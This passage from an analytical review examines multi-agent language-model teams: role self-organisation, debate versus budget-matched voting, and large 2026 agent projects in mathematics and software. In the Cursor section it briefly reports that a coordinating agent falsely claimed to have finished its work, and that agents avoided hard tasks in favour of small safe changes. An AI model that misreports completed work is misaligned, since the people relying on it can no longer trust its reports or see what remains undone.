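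More importantly, a new name does not show that an agent did anything new. An agent calling itself a "risk analyst" and another calling itself a "hazard assessor" could write the same paragraph. Language models easily produce varied job titles, and an agent that reads the titles already taken has an obvious reason to pick another.

The lack of stable roles may also be due more to the scaffold than to the agents. An agent will stick to a speciality only if its prompt contains some record of it. In another series of runs, the agents had skill profiles that developed over time, and the program matched agents to subtasks by competence. Those groups scored between 0.75 and 0.91 on the author's 0-to-1 scale of role stability, while the groups that chose their roles freely scored almost 0.

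Agents' behaviour is a better test of specialisation. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) put seven different language models in group conversations without assigning roles, and had two other models classify 13,786 messages on six dimensions of behaviour. The agents behaved differently from one another, but less so when the researchers removed all the supporting text from the prompts. The differences therefore depended partly on the prompts, and some may simply reflect the different models.

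Yang and colleagues measured how often all three agents gave their own final answer in the first cycle, which means that each had solved the whole problem. This happened at most 12% of the time when the agents had roles and at least 84% of the time when they didn't. The agents without roles hardly divided the work, even though they worked in a fixed order and could read what the others had written, much like those in the sequential protocol.

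This is a problem for the claim that a fixed order is enough to make agents specialise. The most likely reason for the different results is that the March 2026 agents had to choose a role and Yang and colleagues' agents did not. The difference could also come from the task, since a mathematics problem with one answer is harder to share out than a business plan, or from Yang and colleagues' prompt, which discouraged specialisation by asking every agent for its current best answer. But if agents take on roles only when a prompt asks them to, they are only filling in the details of a division of labour that the designer suggested.

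As with Riedl's theory-of-mind prompt, the details could still be self-organised, because no coordinator decides them and the fourth agent's choice depends on what the first three wrote. The allocation of roles probably passes Bedau's test. But this is a much weaker claim than saying that agents spontaneously invent specialised roles.

### Agents that stepped aside

The author also counts abstention as emergent. Under the sequential protocol, an agent could decline to contribute if it judged it had nothing useful to add. Claude agents did so 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. In one representative experiment, 60 agents did not contribute, 38 of them by their own decision. With a coordinator, 60 also did not contribute, all because the coordinator left them out.

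The prompt gave the agents the option to abstain, so it is not surprising that some did. It would be interesting to know whether the right agents abstained. The author points out that groups with voluntary abstention scored 0.875 and those without it 0.767, but these are again the scores of the sequential and coordinator protocols, which differ for the reasons already given.

The figures for abstention are also inconsistent. A chart gives the voluntary share as 38%, but 38 out of 60 is 63%. According to the text, weaker models abstain too much and leave parts of the task undone. But GLM-5, the paper's example of a weak model, abstained less than a tenth as often as Claude.

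Agents may not step aside at the right moments. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, let teams coordinate freely and compared each team with its most expert member. The teams consistently did worse, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning tasks, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents could identify the expert but did not use its knowledge well. A simple check for the March 2026 experiment would be to rerun some tasks with the abstaining agents forced to contribute. If their judgement was good, the score should stay the same or fall.

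### How reliable are the scores?

Language models did all the scoring. The author used GPT-4o as the judge in some series and GPT-5.4 in others, and warns that scores from different series are not comparable. For example, groups running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.948 on multi-phase tasks in one series, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups scored 0.875 in another, but this does not show that the smaller model is better.

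The author acknowledges that a judge may also prefer long answers. This could favour the sequential protocol, because its later agents can add to everything written before them. The author recommends having people score 50 to 100 of the tasks, which would be an easy way to check.

Some of the tasks were too easy to distinguish good organisation from bad. GPT-4.1-mini groups scored 0.986 and 0.992 on the two easiest levels, leaving almost no room for improvement, but only 0.614 on the hardest level, where tasks involve an adversary. The scores of 0.875 and 0.767 are both well below the maximum, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them. But Claude and DeepSeek groups both scored the maximum 4.00 out of 4 for relevance to the mission under the sequential protocol, so that part of the score doesn't show which model organised itself better.

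The experiment had no single-agent baseline. The smallest groups had four agents, so the results don't show that a group was better than one agent with the same task and more time to work on it. The size of the experiment is also uncertain, because the paper's headline figure is 25,000 tasks but its design table adds up to 20,810. The missing 4,190 tasks would not change the main comparisons, but it is unclear which runs the larger figure includes.

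### The missing control

The experiment needs a group with assigned roles that works in the same order and sees the same information as the group that chose its roles. A third group with no roles would show whether roles are useful at all.

| Group | Roles | What each agent sees | Already tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sequence | Each agent chooses | Predecessors' finished work | Yes |
| Assigned sequence | A coordinator assigns them in advance | Predecessors' finished work | No |
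| Sequence without roles | None | Predecessors' finished work | No |
| Coordinator | A coordinator assigns them in advance | The coordinator's plan | Yes |

All four groups should use the same model, tasks and number of calls, and every agent should be able to abstain. The judge should see the final work without role names. The gap between the free and assigned sequences would then measure the value of choosing roles, and the gap between the assigned sequence and the coordinator group would measure the value of seeing finished work. If the assigned sequence scored about 0.875, choosing roles would have contributed nothing, whereas a score of about 0.767 would mean it accounted for the whole advantage.

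A coordinator might write bad roles, which would make self-chosen roles look better than they are. To rule this out, the researcher could record the roles that agents chose in one run and assign them, in the same order, to a new group with the same task. The new group's roles would be as good as the self-chosen ones but would not respond to what its own members wrote. If groups that chose their own roles still scored higher, their advantage would have to come from agents adjusting to one another during the run, which would be good evidence that self-organisation improves the work.

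Yang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the advantage would come from the information. But their agents could not choose roles, and their problems were less varied than the tasks in the March 2026 experiment, so groups free to choose their roles could still do slightly better.

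## Teams against a single agent with the same computing budget

The March 2026 experiment on roles had no single-agent baseline. A fair baseline must give a single agent, or independent samples from one, the same amount of computation as the group, because language models usually answer better with more attempts or more time to think. Researchers have made such budget-matched comparisons most often for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

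### Debate, round by round

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate procedure in which every agent answers alone in the first round. The program then shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning and asks for an updated answer. Later rounds repeat this step.

In one example, the agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 1 gets the algebra wrong and answers 225, while Agent 2 correctly answers 595. In the second round, Agent 1 adopts Agent 2's figure of 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the third, it reads Agent 2's solution again and switches to 595.

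The main tests used three GPT-3.5 agents and two rounds. The last column counts the model calls that each method needs per problem.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 1 |
| Majority vote among three agents | 69.0% | 81.0% | 3 |
| Debate among three agents | 81.8% | 85.0% | 6 |

Debate scored highest on both tasks, but it made twice as many calls as the vote, and its second-round prompts were longer because they contained the other agents' answers. On school mathematics, it led the vote by four points, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about five points). Its 13-point lead on arithmetic is harder to attribute to extra computation, because going from one sample to three had added only two points, so three more would probably not have added 13. Du and colleagues also found problems on which every agent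 was wrong at first but the debate reached the right answer, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

### What 15 calls can buy

The confound grows with the size of the debate. Five agents over three rounds make 15 calls, counting the first answers as a round, so a fair opponent should also get 15. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least eight of the 15 samples are:

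*P* = Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 8 to 15, ≈ 0.79

The vote is right 79% of the time, although no agent has read another's answer. A debate that scored 75% would be worse than the vote, even though it would look like a large improvement on a single answer, which is right 60% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the samples make their mistakes independently. If all 15 always gave the same answer, the vote's accuracy would stay at 60%. Samples from one model usually fall between these two cases. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a simple case in which all the samples share one outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If ρ is 0.3, a vote of 15 is right about 73% of the time. A vote of unlimited samples would be right at most 88% of the time, because the samples would still share a wrong answer 12% of the time. Voting lowers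 accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If each sample is right 40% of the time, the majority of 15 is right only 21% of the time.

Equal numbers of calls still favour the debate, since its agents read more text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single agents, gives the number of independent samples that use as many tokens, or pieces of text, as one debate:

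*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. If the question and answer are equally long, *r* is ½, and five agents over three rounds use as many tokens as 35 samples. If each sample is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 35 samples is right about 89% of the time.

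### Voting before the debate starts

A simpler way to test debate is to compare it with a vote on the agents' first-round answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) did this with five agents, seven sets of questions and nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in who read whose answers.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Best of nine debates |
|---|---|---|---|
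| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Every debate starts with the same kind of first answers that the vote uses, so the vote always takes less computation and the budgets don't need to match exactly. If the vote does better, extra computation cannot explain why. Debate was ahead on some individual tests, including one on medicine. On arithmetic, though, the agents had the right answers at the start and lost many of them by debating. The Qwen vote was right 99% of the time, while the longest debate in which every agent read all the others was right only 67% of the time.

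Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents treat each answer they read as one more piece of evidence. If an agent gives the right answer a 60% chance and its peers are each right 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the answers it reads will be right. Its belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but the expected value stays at 60%. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. The result depends on agents counting answers without judging the arguments behind them. Debate can help if good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, and it did help when Choi and colleagues changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence.

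Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the case where arguments matter. If in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*, debate raises the agents' average accuracy only while that accuracy is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. A group that starts at 50% accuracy improves, but a group that starts at 80% gets worse, even though a wrong agent is twice as likely to become right as a right agent is to become wrong. Debate can therefore stop being useful as models get better.

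### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (April 2026) gave single agents and teams the same allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a model produces while reasoning before its final answer, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Multi-hop questions require a chain of facts, such as who directed a film and then where that person was born. Tran and Kiela used questions from FRAMES and only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

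The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while five kinds of team had to divide it. The sequential team was the closest equivalent to a single agent. A planner split the question into steps, each worker passed its result to the next, and a final agent combined the results. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two collections.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
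|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams scored higher at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning. Above that, the single agent had the best average, but at 10,000 tokens it led debate by only 0.6 percentage points. "Outperform" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for the larger budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored higher than the single agent at 5,000 tokens, by 47.0% to 41.9%. A single agent prompted to consider several interpretations before answering scored 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

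The token budget was an upper limit, and the systems used different amounts of it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote about half as much visible reasoning as the sequential team, yet it answered 124 questions that the team got wrong and missed 72 that the team got right. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things per question, and when it failed, it had often drifted away from the question.

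### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that the single agent can read, and *M* a message that a team member writes from *C*. The information that *C* and *M* together give about *Y* can be split in two ways:

*I*(*Y*; *C*, *M*) = *I*(*Y*; *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*)

*I*(*Y*; *C*, *M*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*)

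The last term in the first line is what the message adds for someone who already has *C*. It is zero, because the writer had nothing else to draw on except chance. The last term in the second line cannot be negative. It follows that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

A message cannot hold more information about the answer than the text it was written from, a result known as the data processing inequality. The best possible single agent could write the same message to itself and answer from it, so it makes no more errors than the best possible team.

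The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but real models overlook things, especially in long texts. The argument's measure of information also ignores the work needed to extract that information. The product of two large primes fully determines its factors, for example, but a message that names them saves the reader an enormous calculation. If applied to an agent's own notes, the inequality would also imply that thinking step by step is pointless. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this limit and says that the theory does not settle whether debate or voting will do better with the same number of tokens.

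Tran and Kiela tested the assumption by damaging the text given to Qwen3. When they masked 70% of it or replaced 70% with random words, the sequential team did better than the single agent, but at 30% the single agent was ahead. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a clear lead at any level. The assumption therefore matters, although few real documents are damaged so badly.

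### PACE

PACE, published in November 2026, distinguishes three ways of using computation. *More samples* means combining independent answers by a fixed rule, such as a vote. *More thinking* means one agent building on its own earlier output. A system counts as *more agents* only if at least one call reads the output of another line of work. PACE credits a team with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the matched resource as the team did. A baseline that used no more than the team is enough to rule out a gain.

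Choi and colleagues found that an ordinary two-round debate beat a single answer by about 4.5 percentage points, averaged over both models. But voting on five samples before any debate had already added about eight points, and debating then reduced that gain by about three.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7%, while a vote using the same number of tokens would have scored an estimated 58.1%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of the debate, so the debate could have had a small advantage. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Replacing the agents' messages with text about other questions lowered the debate score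 only to 55.0%, which suggests that the content of the messages contributed little.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about longer thinking. Llama 3.1 8B has no separate thinking mode, and it used fewer tokens when prompted to think more. PACE relies on Tran and Kiela for that part of the comparison.

The rest of the paper pools results from nine published studies. Across 474 comparisons between a team and a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the team did no better in 74% and was 4.2 points less accurate on average. Many reported gains also depended on a weak baseline. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team had beaten a single answer, the gain disappeared when the team was compared with a set of sampled answers.

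The pooled figure is less decisive than it looks. Only two of the nine studies, those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues, matched budgets. They supply 114 of the 474 contrasts, in which teams were only 1.2 points behind on average. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and most of the tests gave every agent the same question and evidence, so teams had little chance to benefit from dividing up information. The collection does show that beating a single answer is poor evidence of teamwork, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that it does not show how often teams win in general.

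### Where teams gained and lost

Teams have a better chance of beating a single agent in the study by Kim and colleagues, because its tasks require agents to use tools and respond to what they find. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same prompts, tools and limit on total steps. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score.

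| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | about 55% (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9.2%) | about 21% (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+5.6%) | about 56% (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+1.7%) | 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2.1%) | 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39.1%) | 17.0% (−70.0%) |

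Records of the runs suggest why teams helped in finance but not in planning. A single financial analyst agent searched for news, then company filings, and finished without researching broadly enough. In a team, one agent could read the news, another the filings and a third the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of the budget for crafting.

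In finance, the worst team was the one whose members exchanged no messages, yet it gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for the best team. Most of the best team's improvement therefore came from having several agents search in parallel, and communication can account for at most the remaining 8 points or so.

Extra computation may also have contributed to the finance team's gain. Kim and colleagues say that all systems used the same average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for teams with a coordinator, and the two had almost the same overall success rate. The two claims cannot both be true of the same tokens, and the second implies that teams with a coordinator used about three times as many as single agents. A vote or a longer search by one agent, given the same number of tokens as the finance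 team, would help show how much of the gain came from teamwork.

Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents is unlikely to help. This threshold comes from a term in their statistical model that lost significance when they allowed for having only six kinds of task. Stronger evidence is that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, although each combination used only 20 problems. The office tasks are an exception, because the best team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. Kim and colleagues also tested no more than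 nine agents, far fewer than some companies now use in teams for mathematics and software.

### When a team should win

Separable work is the clearest case for using a team, but a task that looks separable may not be. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. Two agents can write different files at the same time, but if each file depends on choices made in the other, they have to keep exchanging information that a single agent would already have.

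Long tasks also favour teams, because a single agent's context grows with each step, which makes errors more likely. Anchan and Sen consider an agent that must reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time without a single error. Handing over to a fresh agent every five steps keeps the context short, but the summary passed on at each handover may lose information. With failure rates they chose as an illustration, the chances of finishing without an error are as follows.

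| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

They then measured both drawbacks for one model on an actual ledger task and predicted that handing over would start to help at about ten transactions. Handing over did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. They did not test fewer than 20 transactions, so they did not observe where handing over starts to help.

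The benefit of a second agent comes from its fresh context, which a program can also provide by replacing a single agent's history with a summary every few steps. Two agents with the same model and tools differ only in their histories, so whether to call this setup one agent or a team is largely a matter of taste.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that combines separable work with a long context. The system must work out from tables of share prices and a list of trades which investor could first have reached a certain profit. Six programs that design teams automatically generally did worse than a vote of five samples, often at more than ten times the cost. A team designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%. In that team, one agent turned the question into a set format, others looked up each investor's prices and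 did the sums, and ordinary code assigned the work and compared the results. Some of the gain may be due to the code, which the single agent did not have. The gain also involved no self-organisation, because the experts had fixed who did what before the run began.

The data processing inequality does not rule out an advantage for a team whose agents have different information, since no agent starts with the whole of *C*. In another PACE experiment, five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time and a vote of 30 separate answers 1.0%, but debate with irrelevant messages scored 24.8% and a random choice would have been right 25% of the time. All the agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases.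 A single agent that received every fact was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. It is better to put the information in one place where possible, and a team makes sense when privacy, access rights or the volume of information prevents that.

Reliable checking can make a debate improve accuracy when it would otherwise reduce it. In the earlier example, where agents start at 80%, a round corrects four answers in every hundred and makes eight correct ones wrong. If a checker lets the corrections through and blocks more than half of the harmful changes, the round raises accuracy overall. Running a program's tests is a good check of this kind, but a fair comparison must let the single agent run them too.

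Another language model is a less dependable checker. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared single agents with teams that looked for defects in financial documents. The teams used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens. With the three models whose single agents missed some of the hidden defects, the teams caught eight to ten percentage points more of the hidden defects, but they raised more false alarms with every model. When missed defects and false alarms counted equally, accuracy changed by no more than two points. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the single agent found every defect, while the team missed two and raised 15 more false alarms.

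## Large agent teams in mathematics and software

The teams in the budget-matched comparisons were small, but in 2026 companies ran teams of hundreds or thousands of agents. In mathematics, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and dozens of Anthropic agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents. In software, the coding-tool company Cursor had agents build a web browser and published several designs that failed along the way.

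People set the goal in all four projects. The table shows how the rest of the work was shared out.

| Project | Who split the work | How agents shared results | What checked the work | What people did during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Researchers, between groups of agents | Messages within each group | Lean, a proof-checking language, once the agents had a proof | Moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups |
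| Fermat, first run | The agents | A public graph of statements and proofs | Lean, one statement at a time | Set some priorities and gave encouragement |
| Fermat, second run | People supplied 60 statements, and a lead agent assigned work | A database and a shared code repository | Lean and an automatic grader | Nothing, apart from reminders sent by a program |
| Web browser | Planner agents | A shared code repository and written reports | Mainly the compiler, with some errors allowed | Nothing, but they rewrote the instructions between runs |

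### 10,000 agents and a fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. The agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the researchers set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that two had been solved. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups had to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others had to find a case where it breaks down.

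A team of nearly 100 agents then solved an easier related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the solution to the easier problem in those agents' prompts. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received these ideas. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

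The researchers therefore coordinated the groups, although the ideas they passed on came from the agents. Agents within each group may have coordinated less than the size of the team suggests. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of their effort went into their own reasoning and code. OpenAI did not publish how the agents in a group chose their tasks, so outsiders cannot tell whether any became leaders or specialists.

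There is also a dispute about whether the proof drew on outside ideas. Scientific American reports that it used a method similar to one the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already using. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

### How agents divided up Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers if the exponent *n* is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and Anthropic's agents had to formalise it, which means writing out every step in Lean so that a computer can check the proof.

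The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents "quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively". The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere had designed for this kind of work.

The main device in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the proof-sketch. Suppose an agent is trying to prove a theorem T that would follow from two lemmas, A and B. The agent posts A and B as separate statements and submits a proof of T that assumes both. Lean can check this proof before anyone has proved A or B. The two lemmas then appear as open problems, and other agents can work on either without reading or compiling the proof of T. If A is too hard to prove directly, an agent can split it in the same way. Once A and B both have proofs, the platform marks T as proved.

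Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so one agent cannot make another's work useless by changing a definition. The platform also keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, and agents used this graph to decide what to attempt next.

This is a shared board with stricter rules, and the division of labour it produced is closer to self-organisation than anything in the Navier–Stokes run. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, and any agent could split one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But people designed the board, and Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sometimes set priorities, as in "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

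The agents also reviewed one another's statements before working on them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone had tried to write a proof, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines. Much of that length is duplication, because the agents proved each statement in isolation. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

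### The second Fermat run

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a rerun without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. The prompt made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database. They submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a program graded them.

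This team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

The improvement does not show that a lead with helpers works better than a graph. The second team ran on a newer model, started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, and had a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. Martin writes that the agents got no guidance on organising themselves beyond the roles of lead and helper, but the list already provided much of the division of labour, which the first team had to work out for itself.

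### Why Cursor gave up on equal roles

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor's agents started with equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

The locks caused most of the early trouble. Agents held them for too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without one. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected a change if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. This cut the waiting but exposed a deeper problem. The agents avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes, so none of them took on the hard parts of the browser.

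Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In the first, a planner wrote a plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another cycle. Every cycle had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then merged the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously, but this agent had too many jobs. It stopped creating tasks, did work itself and said it had finished when it hadn't.

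The final design is a tree. A planner at the top divides the project and can create sub-planners, which divide their parts further. Workers at the bottom each do one task on a private copy of the code. They have no information about the rest of the system, and when they finish, they send a report to the planner that assigned the task. Cursor also removed an agent that had checked and combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. The system ran for a week and saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak.

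Lin notes that the tree resembles a human software team and suggests that this is "emergent behavior", since nobody trained the models to work that way. That seems wrong, because Cursor's engineers chose the planner and worker roles after watching other arrangements fail. They let the agents determine the tree's shape by deciding how many sub-planners to create and where to divide the work.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but struggle when they work as long-lived peers without a hierarchy.

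A hierarchy of planners and workers was not enough by itself either. In July 2026, Cursor tested its old and new systems, which both had this hierarchy, on rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that after four hours the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

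The difference was greatest with the model Grok 4.5. The old system made 68,000 changes in two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts, so Cursor paused it. Its planners had also built three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Its planners had to make sure that no two branches of the tree decided the same question, and they recorded their decisions in shared documents. When two workers' changes clashed, a third agent resolved the conflict.

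The old and new systems used the same models and had the same amount of time, so the comparison is good evidence that the scaffold matters. But Cursor changed many things at once, including the software that stores the code, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

### Automatic checking as a substitute for coordination

On Prove2Me, any agent could split a statement or take an open one, much the same freedom that Cursor's first agents had. This approach worked on Prove2Me, probably because a proof checker does much of what a manager would otherwise do.

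If each of the 29,511 theorems had a one in a thousand chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be 0.999²⁹⁵¹¹, or about one in seven trillion. A team without a checker would have to review everything repeatedly, and each agent would need to know whose work to trust. Lean rejects a wrong proof, so the only loss is the time spent on it. An agent can build on another agent's lemma without reading the proof, and no harm is done if two agents prove the same thing or one of them gives up.

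Agents can also learn about each other's changes from a checker, such as a compiler. Cursor allowed an agent to change a central piece of code if it left a comment explaining why. Everything that depended on the old version then failed to compile. Each agent that hit one of these errors found the comment and updated its own part, so the agent that made the change didn't have to work out which others to notify.

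This works only if an error stays local. When Cursor required every saved change to be free of errors, a single typo could stall the whole team. Many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor got more done by tolerating a small, steady number of errors and suggested a clean-up before release. Prove2Me avoids the problem because an unproved lemma delays only the theorems that depend on it.

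Passing a checker also doesn't show that the team is working on the right thing. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues address this by having people check only the final goal, the definitions it uses and the main milestones. A badly chosen lemma in between can waste effort, but it cannot make the final theorem false. Software is harder in this respect, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

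The checker itself can be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus few-line proof appear correct. Anthropic had also run its proof through nanoda, a separately written checker, which accepted all of it.

### How much came from interaction?

These teams showed that thousands of agents can work on one problem for days and finish it. It is unclear how much the agents gained from working together, because none of the developers reported running a single agent, or agents working separately, with the same computing budget.

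Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do up to 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. But ten thousand agents that never exchanged a message would have worked just as fast. A fair control for Navier–Stokes would give separate agents the same prompts and the same number of tokens, then use Lean to check whether any of them had found a proof. If any had, that would show the messages were unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", so nobody is likely to run this control soon.

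The Fermat agents did rely on one another's lemmas in their proofs, but one agent with enough time could have built on its own lemmas in the same way. The number of agents is also a poor guide to what a team can produce. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalised a textbook in 13 days, in 151,000 lines. An earlier project had used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines in a week. The six agents ran on newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the platform.

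The same doubt applies to ordinary coding products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has offered agent teams since February 2026. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that delegates to teammates working in parallel. Yet Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use several agents where one would do better.

### From prompting to training

People wrote the prompts and scaffolds that coordinated all of these teams, and such prompts do not transfer reliably. Lin found that prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. When Cursor tried GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite experiment, the agents went into runaway spirals that no other model had produced. Cursor left the model out because there was no time to rewrite the prompts for it.

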